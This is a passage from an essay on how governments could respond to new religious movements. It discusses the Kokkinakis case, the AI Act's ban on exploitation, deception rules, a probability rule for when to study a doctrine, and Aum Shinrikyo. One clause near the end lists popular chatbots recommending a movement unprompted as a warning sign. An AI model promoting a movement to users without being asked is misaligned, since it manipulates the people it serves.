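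The reply is right in principle, but a Greek case shows how it can fail. A Greek law of 1938 banned attempts to change people's religion by fraud or by exploiting their inexperience, trust or need. The law reads like a rule about methods, but the police used it to arrest Minos Kokkinakis, a Jehovah's Witness, more than sixty times. In 1986 he was convicted for discussing religion with the wife of an Orthodox cantor at her home. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 1993 that the conviction had violated his freedom of religion, because the Greek courts had repeated the wording of the law without showing that he had used improper means. The EU's AI Act also bans exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation. It is narrower than the Greek law because it requires significant harm, but regulators could stretch the word "exploit" in the same way.

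Rules about deception are safest when they concern facts that a court can check and the speaker knows, such as whether the user is talking to a machine, who pays for it, what membership costs and what happens to people who leave. A promise of eternal life isn't deception in this sense if the speaker believes it. The rules should also apply to old churches and political parties, because that is fair and because powerful institutions will then resist attempts to broaden them. These rules would not stop a sincere movement that does great harm by honest means, and a free society has to answer such a movement with arguments about its content.

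### When to prepare for a particular doctrine

Preparation should shift to what a particular movement says when that movement's share of the expected harm passes the tipping point, which is 19% on the original figures. A few years of observation can raise a share that far. Suppose a movement starts with a 5% share and then grows fast for five years. If 60% of movements that eventually succeed grow like that and only 10% of others do, its odds rise sixfold, from 1:19 to 6:19, and its share rises from 5% to 24%.

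Officials can usually wait for such evidence because movements grow slowly compared with epidemics. A group with 100,000 members that grows by 40% a year needs almost seven years to reach a million, and one that doubles every year still needs more than three. A prepared team could study the group's teaching and publish a careful response in a few months. Movements change what they teach as they grow, so a rebuttal written ten years earlier would probably have addressed the wrong version of the doctrine.

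A group's size is a poor trigger for action when the danger is violence. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religion, had only about 10,000 members in Japan when it released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people. More than five years earlier, its members had murdered a lawyer who opposed the group, along with his wife and baby son. The signs to watch for in such a group are crimes, weapons and threats against people who leave, and the police can act on these without reading its scriptures. Once such signs appear, someone should still read the scriptures, because a date for the end of the world or a duty to kill unbelievers would help the police judge how urgent the danger is.

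Several milder signs together would also justify a close look at the content: growth that continues for three years in independent surveys, members who stop medical treatment or cut off their families because they are told to, and popular chatbots that begin to recommend the movement without being asked. A team that sees these signs should talk to both current and former members. It should also check the movement's factual claims before deciding to oppose it, and acknowledge any that turn out to be true.
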